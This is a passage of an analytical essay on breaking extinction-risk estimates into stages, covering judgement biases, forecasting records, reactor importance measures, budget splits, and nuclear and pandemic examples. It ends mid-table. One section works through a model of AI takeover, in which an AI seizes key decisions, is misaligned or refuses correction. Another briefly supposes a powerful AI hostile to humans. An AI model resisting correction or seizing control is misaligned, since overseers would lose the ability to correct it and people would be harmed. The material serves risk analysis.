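Estimating by stages makes sense only if people judge the parts of a problem better than the whole. Psychologists began testing this in the 1970s, with mixed results.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Participants overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases their judgements stayed too close to the probability of a single event. For example, seven draws that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 48% of the time, but people tend to guess higher because each draw seems safe.

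Practice doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating the probability that several events will all happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience with the individual events. Participants' estimates for combinations then tracked the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high. So someone who judges a whole path to extinction at once may well overestimate its probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the stages would remove that error. But the result is accurate only if the stage probabilities are about right, and for extinction those probabilities aren't known.

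People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some experienced mechanics saw seven branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems", and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among them. Others saw a version without three of the main branches. They should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

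Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for this. Missing causes may be hard to think of, the catch-all branch may be ambiguous, or people may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Any of these could also affect the experts who write a list of extinction risks and the people who read it.

The layout matters too. Another finding in *Fault Trees* was that a branch seemed more important when people saw it as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler made this part of a general theory in 1994, in which "unpacking" an event into its possible forms usually raises the probability that people give it. An analyst who lists laboratory accidents and terrorism separately, but leaves natural outbreaks as one item, may make human-caused pandemics look more likely just by doing so. (Dividing one path into successive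 stages might have the opposite effect, which is the worry behind the multiple-stage fallacy.)

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested multiplication directly. It randomly assigned 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, to estimate quantities either whole or as a product of parts. The table shows the typical error as a ratio, so 2 means an estimate was too high or too low by a factor of two.

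| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error when judged whole | Error when judged in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
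| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Estimating in parts improved accuracy for five of the six very large quantities and reduced it for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold gain for the large quantities, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

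They advise using the technique when the total is extreme and very uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate than the total, and the errors in the parts don't all point the same way. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Splitting the estimate for Argentine immigrants made it almost ten times worse, because people were as unsure about each part as about the total.

Extinction risk is extreme and uncertain. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that very small probabilities could also count as extreme, though their problems all involved ordinary quantities. The harder condition to meet is that the parts be easier to estimate than the whole. The chance of a laboratory escape is probably easier to estimate than the chance of extinction, but the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone may not be. If it isn't, most of the uncertainty ends up in the final stage.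 Dividing the risk is still useful then, because it keeps a guess about survival from affecting the estimates based on evidence.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, checks shorter-term forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened. Participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

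One mistake about the speed of AI progress would explain all four of these results, so they shouldn't count as separate failures. Participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they didn't underestimate every technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

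Forecasters underestimated AI progress in other contests too, though not always. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and found that both experts and superforecasters expected too little progress. The machine-learning researchers had adjusted by the second year, but the superforecasters had not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was close on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test that SaferAI uses as one of its indicators.

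Mistakes about AI progress mainly affect the estimates for the early stages. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. So a superforecaster who had expected such AI too late might need to raise their overall estimate about fourfold. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey question covered extinction from any cause, while the tournament question covered only extinction caused by AI.

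The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy so far on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. People who did well at this tended to give lower risks. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters had the advantage because they were better at predicting one another, which may be because they belong to a small group that often discusses forecasts.

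### Which stages have evidence

The evidence is strongest for catastrophes that start in familiar ways, such as influenza outbreaks, equipment failures and common cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper limit on the probability that someone deliberately releases an engineered virus. This limit becomes less reliable if new tools make an attack easier. Benchmarks can measure how capable today's AI systems are, but the chance that a hostile superintelligent AI would start a catastrophe is largely a matter of judgement.

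The spread of damage falls in between. Past epidemics and climate models provide evidence, and the main uncertainty is how governments and ordinary people would respond. For the last stage, researchers can test parts of the problem, such as whether crops will grow in dim light or whether a sealed refuge can feed its occupants for a year. Whether a few thousand survivors would eventually recover is almost entirely a judgement, so the analyst should give it as a range. In the invented catastrophe with a 20% chance of starting and a 10% chance of becoming global, a probability between 0.5% and 20% for the final stage gives a total between 0.01% and 0.4%.

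## Finding the stage where effort lowers the risk most

An analyst can often tell where to spend money without knowing how likely the last stage is. The chance of extinction is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving g halves p whatever the value of e. In the invented catastrophe, where c is 20% and g is 10%, halving g lowers p from 0.01% to 0.005% if e is 0.5%, and from 0.4% to 0.2% if e is 20%. Uncertainty about e therefore affects how much the work is worth, but not whether money lowers the risk more when spent on containment than on prevention.

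### Proportional cuts and percentage points

Multiplying any one of the three factors by some number multiplies p by the same number. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that someone choosing between defence layers should ask which probability the money could halve the most times.

The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, so it can be a fraction. Halvings at different stages add up. Suppose again that one budget could cut c from 20% to 18%, or g from 10% to 4%, or e from 5% to 4%. These cuts equal 0.15, 1.32 and 0.32 halvings. Funding all three would give about 1.8 halvings, which leaves 29% of the original risk.

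Percentage points are a poor guide for comparing stages, because the effect of a fixed cut at one stage depends on the other two factors. Lowering c by d, for example, lowers p by d × g × e. With e at 5%, taking one percentage point off c lowers p from 0.1% to 0.095%, taking one off g lowers it to 0.09%, and taking one off e lowers it to 0.08%. A one-point cut lowers p most at the least probable stage because it removes a larger share of that stage's probability, a fifth of 5% compared with a twentieth of 20%.

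Comparing two programmes by the percentage points they remove can easily give the wrong answer. A laboratory safety programme that cuts c from 20% to 15% leaves a total risk of 0.075%. A refuge programme that cuts e from 5% to 2% leaves only 0.04%, even though it removes three points rather than five.

### Stages that are almost certain

The rule explains why the middle stage is a poor target for a large asteroid. Suppose an enormous effort could cut the chance that the damage becomes global from 99% to 98%. The chance of keeping the damage local would double, from 1% to 2%, but the risk of extinction would fall by only about 1%. Deflecting half the dangerous asteroids, or halving the chance of extinction after an impact, would cut the risk by half.

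In the podcast interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with dice. In his example, people escape disaster only if five ten-sided dice all come up one, so the chance of disaster is 99.999%. If a safety measure allows one of the dice to come up anything from one to five, people are five times as likely to escape, but the chance of disaster is still 99.995%.

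Suppose a disaster happens only if four ten-sided dice come up ten and a fifth comes up nine or ten. Requiring a ten on the fifth die too halves the probability, from 0.002% to 0.001%. The number of other dice doesn't affect this proportion. If a virus must get past several independent safeguards to leave a laboratory, halving the failure rate of one of them halves the chance of escape, whether there are three safeguards or nine. The dice examples therefore give a reason to avoid focusing on stages that are almost bound to go wrong, but no strong reason to prefer very safe stages to moderately safe ones.

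Koehler, the interviewer, objected that a probability might be high only because nobody has tried to lower it, in which case a first attempt could easily halve it. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the pattern is not a mathematical law. He thinks of it in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving from 10% to 20% takes about as much effort as moving from 80% to 90%, since each multiplies the odds by 2.25.

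If a given effort halved the odds at whichever stage it was applied to, it would cut a 10% probability by 47%, a 50% probability by 33%, a 90% probability by 9%, and a 99% probability by 1%.

Whether this model is right depends on why the probability is high. After a large asteroid impact, dust and cold would reach every continent, and stopping one effect would leave the others. But if an outbreak almost always spreads because no one is looking for it, a modest monitoring programme might greatly reduce the probability that it spreads. An analyst who finds a stage with a probability near 100% should therefore check whether many causes are each sufficient to produce that result or a single safeguard is missing.

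Neglect can matter at less extreme probabilities too. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of terrorists releasing an engineered virus. If governments had worked hard to keep dangerous pathogens from terrorists, but nobody had studied technology for slowing a pandemic, the easiest improvements would probably come from the neglected work. He also suspects that society is better at preventing small disasters than at stopping very large ones, because small disasters happen often enough to hold people's attention.

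He makes an exception for a simplified scenario in which one AI system has gained much of the world's power and doesn't want people around. The system would work against any attempt to survive, so he would concentrate on preventing the disaster or keeping it small.

### How engineers measure the importance of a step

Reactor engineers have formal measures for the same problem. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write the total risk as

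R = aX + b

where X is the probability of one step, aX is the risk from every path that includes the step, and b is the risk from every path that avoids it.

For containment in the invented catastrophe, X = g = 10% and a = c × e = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If a second path again contributes 0.3%, b is 0.003 and the total risk is 0.4%. Three common measures then have the following values.

- **Birnbaum importance** is a, which here is 0.01. It is the rate at which the total changes as X changes.
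- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is aX / (aX + b), which here is 0.25. It is the share of the total risk that runs through the step.
- **Risk reduction worth** is (aX + b) / b, which here is 1.33. It is today's risk divided by the risk that would remain if the step could never happen.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, also calculate Birnbaum importance as the total risk if the step is certain to happen minus the total risk if it is certain not to. For containment, that is 1.3% minus 0.3%, or one percentage point. They note a possible weakness, which is that the measure does not depend on how likely the step itself is.

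The two measures rank the stages differently. Birnbaum importance is 0.005 for c, 0.01 for g and 0.02 for e, so survival ranks highest, as it did in the comparison of percentage points. Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.25 for all three, because the same 0.1% of risk depends on every stage of the path. This matches the proportional rule, since halving the probability of any of these stages cuts the total risk by half of that share, or 12.5%.

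Risk reduction worth carries the same information as Fussell-Vesely importance in another form, so it is also equal for all three stages. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommended it to the NRC for choosing which safety features to improve. The report paired it with risk achievement worth, which compares today's risk with the risk if a safeguard failed completely and helps engineers decide what to maintain. If containment were certain to fail, the total risk in the example would rise from 0.4% to 1.3%, a factor of 3.25. Cutting the budget for an existing safeguard can therefore raise the risk far more than improving the safeguard further would lower it.

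A step's share of the risk can rise even if the step itself hasn't changed. Laitonen and Niemelä describe a simple cooling line that fails if its pipe, valve or pump fails. The pump accounts for 99% of the risk and the pipe for about 0.1%. After engineers install a second valve and a more reliable second pump alongside the originals, the line is nearly 500 times less likely to fail, and the same pipe accounts for 47% of the remaining risk. The pipe's Birnbaum importance stays at 1, since a broken pipe always stops the flow, but the pipe is now one of the best places to make the next improvement. Similarly, success in preventing one stage of an extinction risk raises the share of every route that avoids that stage. It doesn't raise the other stages' shares if all the stages are on a single path.

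A Fussell-Vesely figure can still mislead. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, warns that several components can matter as a group even if none matters alone, and that gaps in a risk assessment distort every measure calculated from it. Cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. In some applications, a component counts as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1, or if that importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. The committee prefers to calculate the total risk under each option where possible. Analysts can usually do this for a path with three stages.

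### Splitting a budget

None of these measures includes cost. To add it, an analyst needs a curve that relates spending on a stage to the stage's probability.

Computer security researchers have used such curves since 2002, when Gordon and Loeb proposed two of them in a model of how much a company should spend to prevent breaches. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, use both. One is a power curve. In a version with invented numbers, spending x units on a stage multiplies its probability by

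(1 + x/10)^(−b)

A larger b means the same spending lowers the probability more. (This b is unrelated to the alternative routes above.) If b is 1 for prevention and response and 0.5 for resilience, spending 10 units halves the probability at the prevention stage, and halving it again costs another 20. At the resilience stage, the first halving costs 30.

The best split depends on the proportion by which the next unit would lower each stage's probability. That rate is b / (10 + x) per unit. With nothing yet spent, it is 10% for prevention, 10% for response and 5% for resilience. The first 20 units should therefore be split equally between prevention and response, because their rates fall to 5% once each has received 10 units. After that, resilience should also receive funding, with the money divided so that all three rates stay equal.

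| Budget | Prevention | Response | Resilience | Share of the risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 68% |
| 30 | 14 | 14 | 2 | 15.8% |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.7% |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The best split is 2.5, 2.5 and 0 for a budget of 5, and 14, 14 and 2 for a budget of 30. The stages' starting probabilities don't affect either answer, because the curve describes only proportional changes.

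Cotton-Barratt and colleagues claim that funding all three layers tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". They reason that returns diminish, so once people have taken the cheap opportunities at one layer, another becomes equally good value. The example fits this claim, since resilience gets nothing from the small budget and something from the large one. But it gives less support to their stronger advice to invest significantly in every layer, because resilience gets only 2 of the 30 units. Giving it nothing would leave 16.0% of the risk instead of 15.8%, a much smaller increase than putting everything into one layer would cause.

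Even a small budget is sometimes best spread across all the layers. If b were 1 for all three layers, an equal split would be best at any budget size. Spreading three units evenly would leave 75% of the risk, compared with 77% if they all went to one layer. The claim that only large budgets should cover every layer depends on some layers starting out as better value than others.

Nor do large budgets always call for spreading. On Gordon and Loeb's other curve, an exponential one, spending x units on a stage with probability v changes that probability to

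v^(1 + x/10)

Ten units then cut a 20% probability to 4%, a 10% probability to 1%, and a 5% probability to 0.25%, which are reductions by factors of 5, 10 and 20. The next ten units would reduce each probability by the same factor again, so the whole budget should go to the 5% stage, however large the budget is.

On this curve, each unit of spending removes fewer percentage points of risk than the one before, but the same proportion of the risk that remains. The argument for spreading money depends on that proportion falling. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) measure this with a number that is zero if every halving of the risk costs the same and positive if halvings become more expensive. It is zero for the exponential curve and 1/b for the power curve.

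The exponential curve describes the asteroid case well. Under it, ten units would cut a 99% probability only to 98%. The power curve would let the same ten units halve the probability, which is implausible for an asteroid. But the exponential curve also implies that equally good opportunities never run out. A laboratory that has already adopted the cheapest and most effective safety rules probably can't halve its accident rate again for the same price. For most stages, each halving probably costs more than the last, which favours spreading a large budget across stages. Nobody has measured these curves for extinction risks, so an analyst should test several.

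It can also be best to spend nothing on a layer because the spending does harm elsewhere. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes a theorem about splitting a fixed budget between preventing attacks and detecting them. In that model, detection deflects attacks, which adds to the most extreme losses. Once attackers are capable enough, any spending on detection raises the total risk. The result depends on this deflection, so an analyst would have to show that it occurs for the risk in question.

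### When another route leads to the same outcome

Halving a stage halves the total only if every route passes through it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a tree in which some do not. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people and so fully automate human labour. The tree has four probabilities:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
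- p₂ is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the probability that, after such a takeover, the AI's goals conflict with long-run human flourishing (misalignment).
- p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at the takeover is not corrigible, meaning that it won't correct its goals when circumstances change or a mistake becomes clear.

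Growiec and Prettner use "doom" to mean extinction or permanent disempowerment. A takeover leads there if the AI is misaligned from the start, or if it starts out aligned but can't be corrected later. The total is therefore

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Suppose p₃ and p₄ are both 30%. Out of 1,000 possible takeovers, 300 involve an AI that is misaligned from the start, and 210 of the other 700 involve an AI that isn't corrigible, so 510 end in doom. Now suppose that better alignment research halves p₃. Then 150 takeovers involve an AI that is misaligned from the start, and 30% of the other 850, or 255, involve an AI that isn't corrigible, so 405 end in doom. Halving p₃ therefore reduces the number that end in doom by about 21%.

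Of the 150 cases in which the research prevented initial misalignment, 45 still ended badly because correction failed. For the same reason, a stage's share of the bad outcomes can overstate how much eliminating that stage would lower the risk. Initial misalignment accounts for 300 of the 510 bad outcomes, or 59%. Eliminating it would still leave 300 cases of failed correction among 1,000 takeovers, so the risk would fall by only 41%.

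Halving p₄ also cuts the risk by 21% in this example, and halving both p₃ and p₄ cuts it by 46%. Halving p₁ or p₂ cuts it by 50%, because both routes need the AI to arrive and take over. The proportional rule still holds for stages that all the routes share.

Growiec and Prettner say they know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they offer illustrative sets of values that roughly match various people's overall estimates. For four of these sets, the table also shows the effect of halving p₃ or p₄.

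| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Cut from halving p₃ | Cut from halving p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 17% | 17% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 27% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 24% | 24% |

Two people could agree that the risk is about 20% and still disagree about what to work on. In "Machines of Loving Grace", an improvement in correcting an AI's goals after a takeover is worth more than twice as much as the same proportional improvement in its initial alignment. In "Radically Agnostic", the two are worth the same. In "Chances Are Slim", halving either risk achieves little while the other remains at 90%, so people would need to reduce both.

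We can't conclude from the tree alone that preventing the arrival or the takeover is the best policy, because the tree doesn't include costs. Growiec and Prettner think that fully automated growth would require a takeover, so lowering p₂ could mean giving up large economic gains. The tree also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, either of which could cause a catastrophe without an AI takeover. With those routes included, halving p₂ would cut the total risk by less than half.

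Alternative routes also weaken the claim that an analyst can ignore uncertainty about the last stage. Suppose the other route in the invented catastrophe contributes 0.3%. If e is 0.5%, halving g lowers the total from 0.31% to 0.305%, a cut of under 2%. If e is 20%, the total falls from 0.7% to 0.5%, a cut of 29%. An analyst therefore needs a good estimate of e to choose between this route and the other one, though still not to choose between stages of the same route.

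### Looking for an attacker's bottlenecks

When the danger comes from people, an analyst can also look for the steps those people find hardest. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) do this for cyberattacks by measuring the resources each phase needs. They define a bottleneck as any phase that needs at least 10% of an attack's total resources. They worry that AI could greatly reduce what such a phase needs and so open complex attacks to people who can't manage them today.

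The team divided attacks into seven phases and chose 13 serious attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the WannaCry ransomware. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what each phase would cost a Google security expert of median skill to repeat without AI. Each expert assessed two attacks, estimating the days of work and other expenses for each phase. A second expert commented on any estimate that only one person had made. The team converted the days of work to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

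| Phase | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malicious tool) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to break in) | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery (getting the tool to the target) | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing it remotely) | 6% | 3 |
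| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 3% | 2 |

Halving the probability of any one stage halves the overall risk, because the probabilities of successive stages multiply. The costs of an attack's phases add up instead, so the effect of halving one phase's cost depends on its share of the total. If AI halved the cost of weaponization, the average attack would become roughly 18% cheaper, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%.

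The estimates come from few people and few attacks. One attack, the 2020 breach through the software company SolarWinds, raises the average cost of the "actions on objectives" phase from $16,500 to $525,000. Whether a phase reaches the 10% threshold also depends on how analysts divide an attack. If all seven phases cost the same, each would make up about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck, but an analyst who split each phase in half would find no bottlenecks.

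Murray and colleagues think that likelihood could identify bottlenecks just as well as cost and may suit more kinds of risk. In an attack, the bottlenecks would be the steps where attackers are most likely to fail. Likelihood could also be used for a natural pandemic, which has no attacker's costs to measure.

The attacker's hardest step may not be the best place for a defender to spend money. Building new malware may be hard, but defenders can rarely stop someone from writing code in private. Delivering it by email is easy, but a good, inexpensive filter might block most attempts. Knowing the hardest step is more useful for deciding what to monitor, because more people could carry out the attack if that step became much easier.

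Attackers also adapt, so a defender can't assume that blocking half of today's attempts will halve the damage. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to change their methods as AI changes the cost of each phase, and Ebel and Mitra model an attacker who chooses how many attempts to make. Suppose that success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt. If each attempt has a 36% chance of success, the attacker does best to make between three and four attempts, which gives a 78% chance of getting through. If the defender halves the chance per attempt to 18%, the attacker still makes between three and four attempts, and the overall chance falls only to 50%. But if the defender halves the chance per attempt again, to 9%, an attempt costs more than its expected gain, and the attacker gives up.

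Against a criminal who wants money, then, the second halving could be worth more than the first. But someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might value success so highly that no affordable defence would deter them.

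## Comparing stages across several risks

An analysis of one risk can show which of its stages to work on, but not whether the money would be better spent on another risk. It also understates the value of any defence that works against several risks. Equipment for deflecting asteroids helps only with asteroids, whereas food that grows without sunlight could help after several kinds of catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between risks, though they suggest extending their calculation to give each risk its own c, g and e.

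### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Risk | c (starts) | g (becomes global) | e (kills everyone) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 20% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Asteroid strike | 0.001% | 100% | 10% | 0.0001% |

The total is about 0.2%. A programme that makes laboratories safer and halves the chance that an engineered pandemic starts would cut the total by about 25%. A programme that builds a refuge and halves the last factor for every risk would cut it by 50%. Someone who analysed only the pandemic would call the two programmes equally good. The refuge would match the laboratory programme even if it cut each last factor by only a quarter.

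The size of the risks a defence covers matters more than their number. If sunlight-free food halved the last factor for both nuclear war and asteroids, the total would again fall by about 25%, almost entirely because of the lower risk from nuclear war. Eliminating the asteroid risk would lower the total by one part in 2,000.

### How risks combine

Adding the risks works here because they are small. Large risks overlap, so removing one can lower the total by much less than its own size. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord considers two independent risks of 10% and 90%. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total only to 90%, while removing the 90% risk lowers it to 10%.

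The larger risk (90%) is nine times the size of the smaller one (10%), but removing it raises humanity's chance of survival by 81 percentage points, compared with one point for removing the smaller risk. Removing the smaller risk helps only in the 10% of cases where humanity would survive the larger one, and it would have caused extinction in only 10% of those.

If the two risks never occurred in the same possible future, the total risk would be 100%, and removing the smaller one would lower it by ten percentage points. If the smaller occurred only in futures where the larger did too, removing it would not lower the total. Removing the larger would leave a total of 10% in every case.

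People who disagree about one risk can therefore disagree about the value of work on another. In the most pessimistic of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the chance of doom from AI is 85%. For someone who believed that, removing an independent 0.1% risk of nuclear extinction would lower the total risk by only 0.015 percentage points.

### Preventing a nuclear war by mistake

Published analyses rarely cover every stage. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. This covers only part of the first stage because it excludes deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches.

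In calm periods, a false alarm leads to a nuclear strike only if several things go wrong in turn. A satellite or radar reports a launch, a different type of sensor seems to confirm it, officers judge the threat serious enough to brief the country's leader, and the leader decides to fire before the supposed missiles arrive. In a crisis, one alarm that nobody can explain in time might be enough. Barrett and colleagues multiply the yearly rate of each type of alarm by the probability of each later failure, then add the results.

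The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year and either zero or two serious ones. The most likely value for the yearly chance of a crisis is 2%, which counts the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in 50 years. A crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. On these inputs, the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, yet crises account for about half the risk.

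The estimated chance of war averages 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

Barrett and colleagues then tested two measures. Keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coasts would cut the median from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries did it and to 0.5% if only one did. Lowering the alert level half the time would cut the median to 0.5% if both countries did it and to 0.7% if only one did.

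Moving submarines helps because it gives people more time to explain an alarm. If alarms take y minutes to explain on average, Barrett and colleagues put the chance that one is still unexplained after w minutes at e^(−w/y), where e is about 2.718. If the average were five minutes, an invented figure, 37% of alarms would remain unexplained after five minutes but only 5% after fifteen.

The inputs that most affect the result are the time available for a decision, the number of serious alarms, whether an apparent attack comes from land or sea, and the chance that leaders would fire. There is very little evidence about the last of these. Barrett and colleagues know of one case in which a leader explicitly considered a nuclear response to an alarm, which occurred when Russia detected a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995. They start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely,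 then update on cases in which nobody fired. After a single case, this gives an average launch probability of one in three. They accept that the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, later lowered the overall figure from an average of about 2% a year to about 0.8% by updating on 47 years without an inadvertent nuclear war. The update may count some evidence twice, because the original estimate already used the fact that no leader had fired after an alarm.

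Reducing one risk can also increase another. Barrett and colleagues want further analysis of how both measures would affect other risks, including deliberate nuclear war, before anyone recommends them. For example, a country that expected the other's submarines to stay away might be easier to attack by surprise.

### Health systems and outbreaks of every size

Some defences work against both small disasters and possible extinctions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, consider bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank estimated that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that it would also reduce deaths from biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because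 anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to defeat medical countermeasures.

They estimate the extinction risk in three ways.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 |
| Research on dangerous viruses | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extrapolation from past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

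The estimate in the second row is built from a chain of stages. An earlier risk assessment put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident causes a pandemic between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume a quarter of the research happens in the United States. They give each resulting pandemic a one in 10,000 chance of ending in extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.

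The third row extrapolates from past chemical and biological terrorism, in which attacks that killed at least ten times as many people were about a third as common. Extending this pattern to 5 billion deaths gives a probability of about 0.0014% per attack, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction. They do a similar calculation for wars. But a pattern among small events may not hold for the largest ones. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, rejects a similar extrapolation for earthquakes because rock breaks before it can store enough pressure for a global catastrophe.

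By the same method, protection against a disaster that kills between 10,000 and 100,000 people would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per year of life saved. Preventing extinction therefore looks at least 100 times cheaper. Most of the difference comes from counting about 10¹⁶ years of future human life. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year, the second row rises to between $330,000 and $16 million, above the $100,000 that rich countries usually consider reasonable in health care. Only the survey's estimates stay below that limit. The results also depend heavily on the extinction probability, since the highest figure in the table is 12,500 times the lowest.

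Each of these costs is calculated as if the full $250 billion were spent on one type of disaster. The same health systems would help with all of them, and with ordinary illness, so the programme's total benefit is larger than the benefit in any single row.

### Food without sunlight

Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, need little or no sunlight. They mainly help people survive a catastrophe that has already become global. Denkenberger and colleagues compare research on these foods with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do every human task at least as well as people.

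They ran two versions of their model. One uses a survey of catastrophe researchers and Denkenberger's inputs, and the other uses estimates by co-author Sandberg. The foods could help after a full-scale nuclear war or after a smaller shock that destroys about a tenth of the world's harvest. The table gives the average inputs.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
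| Humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
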